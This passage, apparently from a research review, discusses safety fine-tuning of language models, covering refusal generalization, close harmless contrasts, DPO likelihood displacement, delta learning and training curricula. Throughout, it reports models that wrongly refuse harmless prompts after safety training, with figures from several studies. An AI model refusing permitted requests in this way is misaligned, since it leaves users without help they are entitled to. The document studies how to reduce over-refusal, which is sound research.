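López-Ávila and colleagues wanted an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but keep answering factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 manipulation and propaganda requests, instructed the model to refuse them, and then trained it to give the same refusals without the instruction. In an audit of this procedure, a single attempt failed to produce a usable refusal for almost a fifth of the requests. The researchers retried these with stronger instructions until only 0.2% were left, because the requests a model refuses least readily may be the ones it most needs to train on.

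After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of new requests for manipulation, up from 9.47%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. XSTest doesn't test political persuasion, so refusal had spread well beyond the training topic. The model's rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, so an evaluation that used only harmful requests would have shown the improvement and missed the refusals of safe prompts.

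Gupta, Shah and Zhang, in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found a similar spread in two Llama models (8 billion and 3 billion parameters). They used 5,000 harmful requests in disguise, such as role play. They collected 64 answers to each request from each model, and three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The share of harmful answers was the request's difficulty score. The researchers kept the roughly 2,400 requests that each model answered harmfully sometimes but not always, and paired each request with one of that model's own safe answers.

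They then built five training sets. One began with the hardest half of these requests, one contained a random half, and a control set contained only ordinary harmless prompts. The other two alternated requests one-to-one with disguised harmless requests, which look like attempts to trick the model. One of these used the hard requests and the other used the random ones.

Training on harmful requests alone made the 8B model refuse 32% to 36% of ordinary harmless prompts, up from 4.5%. The 3B model's refusal rate rose from 5.1% to between 44% and 55%. Training on the control set barely changed either model's rate, so the harmful examples caused the increase, not fine-tuning itself.

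These results support the prediction that a model trained only on S+ will refuse too widely. The previous section also suggested that an established habit of answering might limit the spread of refusals. Qwen3-8B and both Llama models had already been trained as helpful assistants, but this evidently did little to limit it. Neither team trained a base model for comparison, so the habit may still have had some effect.

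### Adding the harmless half of the pair

López-Ávila and colleagues next added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each a close counterpart of a harmful one. On these prompts, they penalized the model for departing from how it had responded before safety training, rather than training it to imitate an example answer. They tested it on 1,539 held-out pairs. Both versions of the model they compared also seem to have trained on a set of general harmless prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of the close counterparts.

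The model wrongly refused 32.94% of the harmless halves without the close prompts and 4.16% with them. Correct refusals of the harmful halves also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Signal detection theory separates how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request (d′) from how reluctant it is to refuse (c). Here d′ rose from 1.84 to 2.89 and c rose from −0.48 to 0.29, so the model became both better at telling the requests apart and less ready to refuse. If only its readiness to refuse had changed, cutting wrong refusals to 4.16% would have reduced correct refusals to about 54%. The boundary therefore became steeper, as predicted.

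How close the harmless prompts are to the boundary matters. The next table gives averages over two random seeds after 12 passes through the data, with d′ calculated from the two halves of the pairs.

| Training data | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 1.36 |
| Harmful and general harmless prompts | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 1.77 |
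| Harmful, general harmless and close harmless prompts | 87.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 3.24 |

General harmless prompts nearly eliminated over-refusal on XSTest but left the model refusing almost a third of the harmless halves. The rows aren't perfectly matched, because the harmful sets differ slightly and the answers to the general prompts came from the model itself in the middle row but from an outside source in the bottom row. However, López-Ávila and colleagues report that the close prompts sharply reduced wrong refusals without any general ones, and that combining the two helped only slightly more. This is good evidence that close contrasts help more than distant ones near the boundary, as predicted.

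The benefit didn't extend far. In another comparison, adding close prompts cut Qwen3-8B's refusal of the harmless halves from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, went from 82.0% to 28.7% on the harmless halves and from 18.0% to 19.2% on XSTest. Refusal had spread from politics to almost everything, but the learned willingness to answer stayed mostly within prompts like those in training. In pigeons, the tilted-line experiment suggested the reverse, with inhibition spreading more widely than excitation. The two results are hard to compare, because this model trained on about eight times as many harmful prompts as close harmless ones, and by a different method.

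Prompts can also be close to the boundary in more than one way. López-Ávila and colleagues built another set of nearly 12,000 harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, using expressions such as "liquidate assets" in an investment context. These did reduce over-refusal on XSTest, where models refuse harmless prompts because of their wording. A developer probably needs both kinds of example to prevent both kinds of error.

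The same generator produced the training and test prompts, which is a weakness of the pairs. In both pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless prompt is a factual question and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something. A model could do well just by answering questions and refusing instructions. Testing the model on harmless instructions, such as a request for a neutral summary of the refugee policy, would show whether it was doing this.

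Close examples can be expensive, and they aren't the only remedy. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) points out that for models that accept images, someone has to label subtle combinations of picture and text. It reports a better balance between safety and usefulness from training data the model generated itself, with no close examples. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced outside answers to the general harmless prompts with the model's own. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe answers rose slightly. The animal theories have no obvious counterpart to this effect, because a pigeon in these experiments is always trained on its own pecks.

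Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes training on close contrasts in a commercial product. Anthropic rewrote the rules for the classifier that screens biology requests, adding detailed descriptions of harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. The classifier now blocks far fewer harmless requests. But since Anthropic changed both the rules and the data, the improvement may come as much from a more permissive policy as from better examples.

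### Harder harmful examples

If harmless examples near the boundary help, harmful ones near it might help too. Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their difficulty score measures how often the model failed, not how closely a request resembles a harmless one. The threshold for "hard" was also low, since a request ranked in the hardest half for the 8B model if it produced a harmful answer at least about 9% of the time.

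The table gives their results for the 8B model on one family of disguised requests. The d′ values are approximate because the calculation counts every safe answer to a harmful request as a refusal.

| Training set | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Disguised harmless requests refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
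| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Hard harmful | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Random harmful | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Hard harmful and disguised harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| Random harmful and disguised harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |

When the training mixture included harmless requests, the hard examples made the model safer than the random ones did, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The model refused 49.0% of disguised harmless requests after training on hard examples and 30.0% after training on random ones. On a second test set, the rates were 51.2% and 39.8%. The 3B model also refused more after training on hard examples, with rates of 66.2% against 52.4% on the first set and 72.5% against 54.5% on the second.

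Gupta and colleagues suggest that training only on the hardest requests pushes the model to refuse anything that looks like a trick, while a broader selection teaches it finer distinctions. The 8B model's results are compatible with this, since its d′ is 1.7 with hard examples and 1.9 with random ones. The 3B model's d′ is about 1.4 with either set, so its two versions distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well and differ in how readily they refuse. A simpler explanation for the 3B model is that examples it often gets wrong change it more, because the safe answer was less probable to begin with. The order of the examples also differed between the two sets and may have contributed.

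None of the training sets improved on the original 8B model's d′ of 2.0. Mixing in disguised harmless requests restored most of the discrimination lost in harmful-only training, and the remaining gain in safety came from a greater readiness to refuse. By this measure, Gupta and colleagues' results support the prediction about close contrasts less strongly than those of López-Ávila and colleagues. However, Gupta and colleagues' task was harder. Their harmful and harmless requests were both disguised, and the model had already learned to handle many of them.

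They also chose disguised harmless requests for the mixture because they expected ordinary ones to help less. That is plausible, but none of their five sets combined harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, so they didn't test it.

### What happens inside the model

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why a model keeps refusing harmless prompts even when its training data include correct answers to them. They plotted the internal representations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which processes a prompt in 32 successive layers. At layer 13, harmful prompts and the harmless ones the model tended to refuse formed visibly separate groups, but in deeper layers the groups increasingly overlapped. The model seems to have information that distinguishes the prompts and then to use it less. However, the plots compress thousands of dimensions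 into a few, so groups that overlap in a plot may still be separate in the model.

Their analysis of training is more useful here, because it expresses generalization between prompts as a formula. Take a harmless prompt and let m be the log probability of refusing it minus the log probability of answering it. A small training step on harmful prompts changes m by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\ \bar g_{\text{harm}} \rangle$$

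where η is the learning rate and ḡ_harm is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, which determines the direction of the step. The other two gradients are those that the harmless prompt would produce if its target were a refusal or a helpful answer. The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. If the harmful gradient agrees more with refusing the harmless prompt than with answering it, each step on harmful data makes a wrong refusal more likely. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

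The formula plays much the same role as the overlapping elements in theories of animal learning. It may also explain why refusal spread so much further than permission to answer. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, and Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and so add up. Helpful answers differ from one prompt to the next, and their gradients point in more varied directions.

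A few correct examples near the boundary may not always be enough. Chen and colleagues trained three models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 harmless ones of the kind that models tend to refuse, all with correct responses. On OR-Bench-Hard, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 26% to 66% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 20% to 59% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. For Gemma-7B-it, it fell from 62% to 58%, although it rose on XSTest from 70% to 81%.

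They then changed the training procedure. For the 100 borderline prompts, they removed the part of each gradient that lay along the main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts. They also added a penalty for representing harmful and borderline prompts alike. All three models now answered between 70% and 77% of OR-Bench-Hard without becoming noticeably less safe. So the same examples can help more or less depending on the training method. All three models are old and small by current standards, and larger ones may represent harmful and borderline prompts more differently.

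### Why these experiments don't show a peak shift

These experiments could not have detected a peak shift because the researchers didn't test a graded series of harmful requests more extreme than those in training. They mostly tested harmless requests and harmful ones much like the training examples.

López-Ávila and colleagues found that adding close harmless prompts slightly reduced refusal of the harmful halves. This fits Spence's account, which also predicts a smaller reduction farther from S−. In the earlier example, an S− at 1 lowers the response by 36% at S+ but by only 13% one unit beyond S+. López-Ávila and colleagues could have checked for this pattern, because their generator made about 40% of the harmful requests clear cases, 40% borderline and the rest mixed. However, they reported a single refusal rate for all of them.

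Gupta and colleagues tested the 8B model on plainly harmful requests, but it answered only 1.1% of them harmfully even before the new training. All four training sets with harmful examples lowered this to 0.1% or less. With rates this low, the test could hardly have detected a stronger response, and none of these researchers graded the severity of the refusals.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on 300 requests across ten topics, graded into five levels of harm. The refusal rate was 0.3% for borderline requests (level 3) and 57% for likely harmful ones (level 4). Each request got about three answers, so its refusal rate could essentially only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This made it almost inevitable that almost no request would have a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as evidence of sharp transitions.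 The jump between levels 3 and 4 is better evidence of a steep boundary, although the two levels may just be far apart. Gondil didn't vary the models' training, so even if refusal had peaked at some level, nobody could have attributed the peak to the harmless prompts in the training data.

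## Does training on nearly identical answers push a model past the preferred one?

Training on similar harmful and harmless requests helps a model tell them apart. Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, and it can backfire when those answers are nearly identical. The preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one but less likely overall, and the lost probability sometimes goes to an answer with the opposite meaning. In other cases, learning from the difference between two weak answers teaches a model to give better answers than either.

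### Preferring "No" to "Never"

By 2024, several groups had noticed that preferred answers often become less likely during direct preference optimization (DPO). *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and traced it to similarity between the preferred and rejected answers. In the paper's simplest experiment, a model had to say in one word whether it would make a certain statement. The researchers gave the model a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers.

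When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. The loss still fell, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, had risen by 0.40 on average. But by step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no" with a space in front of it. The result therefore depended heavily on when training stopped.

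Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to an equally good answer, and catastrophic if it moves to a much worse one. The displacement was benign when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it. The initial SFT also seems to matter, because without it only one of their three models shifted towards an opposite answer.

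### How the opposite answer gains

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. It also has an output vector for each word. To score a word, the model multiplies the two lists together, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities. A small training step on a preference pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The score of any word z therefore changes by

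$$\Delta s_z = \eta\,\langle w_z,\ w_{\text{preferred}} - w_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

where w is an output vector and η is the step size. Suppose that "No" has the vector (1, 0.2), "Never" has (1, 0.5) and "Yes" has (−1, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −0.3). With a step size of 1 and a starting hidden state of (1, −0.5), the results are as follows.

| Answer | Change in score per step | Probability before training | Probability after five steps |
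|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −0.06 | 47% | 33% |
| Never (rejected) | −0.15 | 41% | 18% |
| Yes | +0.30 | 12% | 49% |

The model has learned the preference, since "No" is now 1.8 times as likely as "Never" instead of 1.2 times. But "Yes" has become the most likely answer. The first number in each vector separates agreement from disagreement, but "No" and "Never" share it, so it cancels out. Only a minor difference between them remains, and "Yes" happens to be on the favoured side of it. Training on a more distant contrast, "No" over "Yes", avoids this because it raises the scores of both "No" and "Never" and lowers the score of "Yes".

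The vectors in this example are invented, but real ones can have the same property. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" measured only 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. The example also leaves out the changes that real training makes to the output vectors, which favour the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a one-word preferred answer can't lose probability if only the output vectors change.

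### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score predicts more displacement. The score compares H⁺, the sum of the model's hidden states as it processes the preferred answer, with H⁻, the same sum for the rejected answer. It is zero if the two sums are identical, negative if they point in unrelated or opposite directions, and positive if they point the same way and H⁻ is larger, which often happens when the rejected answer is longer.

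To test the score, they ranked preference pairs from a public dataset and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. A model can evidently represent two answers similarly even when their wording differs, so a developer can't find the risky pairs just by reading them.

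Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal always counted as better than a compliant answer. If both refused or both complied, a separate model chose the better one. The chat models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the harmful training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests that weren't in the training data.

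Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant answers. Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. This raised the refusal rate by more than keeping all the pairs and adding an SFT term to the loss. Training on so little data may have limited the damage, but that alone wouldn't explain why the models refused more.

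However, the filter leaves fewer than 20 pairs to train on, because it keeps only 5% of a full training set of about 370. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again above that.

### Comparing displacement with peak shift

In both peak shift and displacement, training on a close contrast can move the strongest response away from the favoured example. Hanson's pigeons shifted only to a neighbouring colour, slightly further from S−, whereas displacement can move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning.

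In the worked example, though, "Yes" does lie beyond "No" on the second number in the vectors, which is 0.5 for "Never", 0.2 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". The model has therefore moved away from the rejected answer and past the preferred one. But the developer cares about the first number, and this pair provides no information about it. In Spence's account, excitation fades with distance from S+, which stops the peak from moving far. In the example, nothing keeps the response close to "No", because a word's score keeps rising the further its vector extends in the favoured direction.

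The probabilities a model gives to all possible answers must add up to 1, so if the preferred answer becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely. A pigeon, by contrast, can peck less at one colour without pecking more at another.

The comparison is still useful because it suggests the same remedy as for peak shift, which is a contrast on each side of the desired response. In the example, the second contrast would be "No" over "Yes". Six steps on "No" over "Never" and one on "No" over "Yes" raise the score of "No" by 1.88 and "Never" by 1.70, and lower "Yes" by 1.40, which is what the developer wants. But the balance between the pairs matters, because one step on each raises "Never" more than "No".

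The earlier proposal to train on pairs that reject a lecturing refusal in favour of a plain one could therefore make the model comply more often, because both answers in each pair are refusals. The developer would also need enough pairs that reject compliance. At most 30% of the pairs in Razin and colleagues' unfiltered data could have been of this kind, and refusals still fell sharply.

### How common and how harmful is it?

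Later work confirms that displacement also occurs outside the training examples and with methods other than DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of preferred answers fell on test data too. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where correct answers gained very little probability or lost some.

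Similarity may not be the only cause of displacement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies agents that use tools, attributes it both to wrong answers that resemble right ones and to wrong answers to which the model already assigned low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes a related effect to rejected answers that are too easy to reject. A developer who removed every pair of similar answers might therefore still see some displacement.

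A large fall in probability can also do little harm. In the safety experiments of *Suan* (2026), DPO sharply reduced the likelihood of preferred answers but still made models more resistant to attacks. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They measured how DPO changed the log probability of each token (a word or word fragment) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall within an answer was typically about 10, which makes that token roughly 22,000 times less likely. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one such fall is enough to make the whole answer far less likely, though the model may only have stopped using a particular phrase.

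*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and argues that displacement is part of learning complex preferences, because probability has to spread from a few favoured answers to many good ones. This is plausible for general helpfulness, where many answers may be equally good. The argument is less reassuring for refusals, because some alternatives to a refusal are harmful.

### Repairing the loss

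Adding an SFT term to the loss directly rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training with such a term left the probability of preferred answers almost unchanged, while the probability of rejected answers fell steeply. The model still lost some ability on tasks outside the training target.

Im and colleagues instead penalize changes in the combined probability of the two answers. They give the example of a model that assigns 40% to answer A, 30% to B and 30% to C, and then learns to prefer B to A. If A and B both become less likely, C becomes more likely even though it never appeared in training. The penalty keeps the total for A and B near 70%, so B's gain has to come mostly from A.

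In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show that the DPO loss permits displacement. The same loss can be derived from an optimization problem that keeps the model close to its starting point only on the answers in the dataset, although DPO is meant to do so on all possible answers. Under mild assumptions, every solution to that problem cuts the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer to at most 37% of its original value. They propose a different loss that avoids this guaranteed fall. They trained their model on summaries of Reddit posts, so their results provide little evidence about refusals.

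Another approach keeps the close pairs but changes how the model learns from them. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to the model and check whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. They combine the results to choose the direction of the update. In the "No" and "Never" example, a change that made both answers less likely would fail this check.

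### Learning from two weak answers

Moving past the preferred answer can be an advantage if that answer isn't very good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. They first tested this with the number of bold section headings in an answer from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is easy to count.

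| Training | Average headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the example, while DPO moved it past the preferred answer, further from the rejected one. After learning to prefer three headings to two, the model produced 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Peak shift would suggest a preference for slightly more than three. The jump to 81 looks more like the behaviour of the people in Lee and Livesey's experiment who followed a rule and responded most accurately at the extremes. By the same process, a developer who consistently prefers slightly more cautious answers could end up with a model that is far too cautious.

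The same approach worked for general ability. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers from a model that scored 45.8 over answers from one that scored 34.3, and its average rose to 59.3. When the preferred answers came from a model that scored 57.5 and the rejected ones from the model that scored 45.8, its average reached 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much stronger models, gave 63.0.

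In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on weak models' answers lowered the average to 56.1, but DPO on the same answers paired with even weaker ones raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier in which each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points towards the truth. Suppose the better of two weak teachers has an alignment of 0.3 with the truth and the worse one 0.1. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a component of 0.2 towards the truth, and the rest of the difference is noise. In many dimensions, that noise rarely reinforces the student's own errors, although training for too long will eventually teach the student the teachers' mistakes. Displacement comes from the same kind of subtraction, but with "No" and "Never" the important part is shared, so it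 cancels out and the remainder determines the result.

This suggests that the gap between the answers should not be too small. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and rated the answers from 1 to 5. They found that the benefit of training grew with the quality gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Only two datasets made the student worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected answers came from models with 32 or 14 billion. The likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell during training, and the small gap may have caused this displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that the displacement was particularly harmful because both answers were much better than the student's own, so the student was learning to avoid good answers.

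Developers have since used the method in a larger project. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but that pairing the same reasoning with poorer answers gave a useful training signal.

However, answers from two different models don't always differ in quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on answers from many models, ranked by another model, and its average score rose by 4.80 percentage points. When they instead used answers from a single pair of models and always preferred the larger model's answer, the score fell by 0.14 points on average across several such pairs.

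They attribute the failure to style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who always chose the answer with bullet points, and guessed when both or neither had them, would identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. The student can therefore reduce its loss by learning to write bullet points. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in style remains. Drawing answers from more models reduced the problem for most of the students tested, even without a judge to rank the answers.

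## Does it help to order training examples from easy to hard?

Pairs of nearly identical answers can harm a model in preference training, so a developer might remove them or leave them until the end. Leaving them until the end is a curriculum, a planned order of examples that usually runs from easy to hard. Curricula have sometimes worked better than random order, but no order has consistently worked best. In several experiments, the apparent benefit of sorting may have come from something else, such as less training on the hardest examples or more recent practice on the kind of problem tested.

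### Removing the hardest preference pairs

Gao and colleagues used DPO to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two public sets of preference pairs. They ranked the pairs by validation loss, then compared three versions of the data: all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. A reward model scored each model's answers to 805 general questions against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

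All four models did better when they trained only on the easier pairs, and sorting those pairs worked about as well as shuffling them. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the hard pairs. On the larger dataset, UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

Gao and colleagues checked three other explanations. If the hardest pairs were mislabelled, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% should have helped, but it didn't. Mixing random pairs into every batch, so that the model kept seeing easy ones, didn't help either, nor did changing the learning rate. However, they ran these checks on only one model, with the smaller and cleaner dataset. The hard pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which contains some mislabelled pairs, so bad labels may explain part of the harm there.

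Researchers who trained Qwen models on pairs sorted from easy to hard concluded that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. But they seem to have found these shares by testing models partway through the sorted list. A model tested at the 64% mark hasn't seen the hardest pairs, but it has also had only 64% of its updates. The smaller model might have peaked earlier because it overfits sooner. Training separate models on shuffled subsets of different difficulty, with the same number of updates for each, would help distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of longer training.

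Gao and colleagues recommend training a model on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, ordered from easiest to hardest. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo to 28.9%, from 12.5% with ordinary DPO. The method tends to produce longer answers, which judges often prefer, but most of the gain remained after correcting for length (15.1% to 27.1%).

### Different kinds of difficulty

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that models trained with DPO gave better answers to general questions when the preference pairs were sorted from easy to hard than when they were in random order.

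The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Pang and colleagues sorted a full dataset, which put the pairs that hurt training last. Gao and colleagues removed those pairs first and then found little benefit from sorting. Sorting may therefore help mainly by delaying the pairs that hurt training.

The two teams also defined difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues used the gap between language models' ratings of the two answers, so a pair rated 9 and 4 would be easy and a pair rated 8 and 7.5 would be hard. Validation loss can rank the same pairs differently. If one of two answers about tax uses last year's threshold, the pair could have a large rating gap but also a high loss, because a small model may not detect the error. Two equally good answers could have a low loss if one is much longer and the model has learned to prefer longer answers.

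Pang and colleagues used the hard pairs for imitation instead of discarding them. Their method, MixDPO, trains on the easier pairs with DPO, then uses SFT on the preferred answers from the hardest 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but the win rate on another test, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The amount of SFT also mattered a great deal. When they treated half the data as hard, the uncorrected win rate dropped to 2.6%, below the 10.2% the model scored before any preference training.

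SFT avoids the problem with close pairs because it doesn't use the rejected answer, so the similarity between the two answers no longer matters. But this also makes it doubtful that the model learned anything special from the hard pairs. Finishing with SFT on the same number of easy pairs might have worked just as well, especially since Pang and colleagues report that the SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency towards overly long answers.

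They also tested the method of Gao and colleagues. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the uncorrected win rate from 16.8% with ordinary DPO to 30.4%. For the instruction-tuned version, it scored 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO. Removing hard pairs is evidently not a safe default for every model, at least without careful tuning.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that difficulty needs more than one measure. They score each pair on how clear the preference is and how complex the prompt is. They estimate complexity from how much a model's sampled answers to the prompt vary. The two scores were almost unrelated in UltraFeedback, with a correlation of 0.12. After ordinary DPO, a model's win rate was 22.2% higher for simple prompts with clear preferences than for complex prompts with unclear ones.

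That gap shows where ordinary training works badly, but it doesn't show which order would work better. Li and colleagues got better results from curricula that moved through both dimensions, but their fixed curricula also updated DPO's reference model during training, which can change the outcome even when the examples aren't sorted.

*MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) also found that easy-to-hard order worked best when using SFT to train models to judge answers in 72 languages. The paper compared it with random order, English first and several combinations. Its training data excluded every example that a weaker model consistently got right, so even the easiest examples were moderately hard. In experiments on people, starting at intermediate difficulty worked better than starting with very easy examples.

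### Curricula for refusal

Almost all of these experiments measured the general quality of answers, which a curriculum could improve without making a model better at judging borderline requests.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) bears more directly on the question. The study used DPO to train three models, whose built-in refusals had been removed, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer was already more similar to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. The method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, divides them into three stages and gradually adds harder pairs within each stage. Compared with ordinary DPO, it reduced harmful answers to unfamiliar types of prompt by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five kinds of attack by 16.5 points.

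The method also replaces the reference model with the current model at the start of each new stage. This matters because DPO's updates shrink as the model's preference for the better answer in a pair grows relative to the reference's. If m is the difference between those two preferences, multiplied by β, the size of the update is proportional to σ(−m). At m = 3, this factor is about 0.05. Replacing the reference resets m to 0 and the factor to 0.5, which makes the update from the same pair about ten times as large. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the models' preference for safe answers jumped at the start of new stages. The new reference may have caused these jumps, though harder pairs were also introduced at the same points. The gains above come from the full method, and Kumar and colleagues tested sorting alone as a separate baseline.

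Their models refused almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This is reassuring, but with so few wrongful refusals to compare, the results can't show whether the curriculum improved judgement near the boundary.

Sorting safety data can also hide poor labels. Before training, Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in one popular dataset were unsafe, because the labels marked only which of two answers was safer. They removed those pairs. A developer who sorted the original data by difficulty might mainly be delaying the pairs with unsafe preferred answers.

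Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, used SFT to train five models on mixtures of refusals and helpful answers. They prepared each mixture in four orders: harmless examples first, refusals first, the two alternating, and random. They then measured the models' refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Random order gave the best separation between the two kinds of prompt in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce with four options.

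This result, which Zbib and colleagues call null, hardly tests order because their training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the models may never have seen them in the intended sequence. The same problem affects one of their DPO results. A Llama model labelled "benign-first" refused 94.9% of harmful prompts and 29.5% of harmless ones, while its "harmful-first" counterpart refused 89.3% and 74.8%. The signal-detection measure d′ was about 2.2 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. Anyone who trusted the labels would have reported a very large effect of order from only one run of each.

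Zbib and colleagues' results do suggest that order can matter during training. When they trained only on refusals, three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 steps, and the other two did so within 30. A curriculum that began with a long block of refusals would therefore at first produce a model that refuses nearly everything. The final result would depend on how completely the later harmless examples reversed this.

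### Which goal comes last?

Developers often train for harmlessness and helpfulness in separate stages. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu et al., 2025) trained Llama-3 in both orders, restricting each stage's updates so that they interfered less with the previous stage.

| Training | Harmless answers to harmful prompts | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only (ordinary DPO) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
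| Helpfulness only (ordinary DPO) | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

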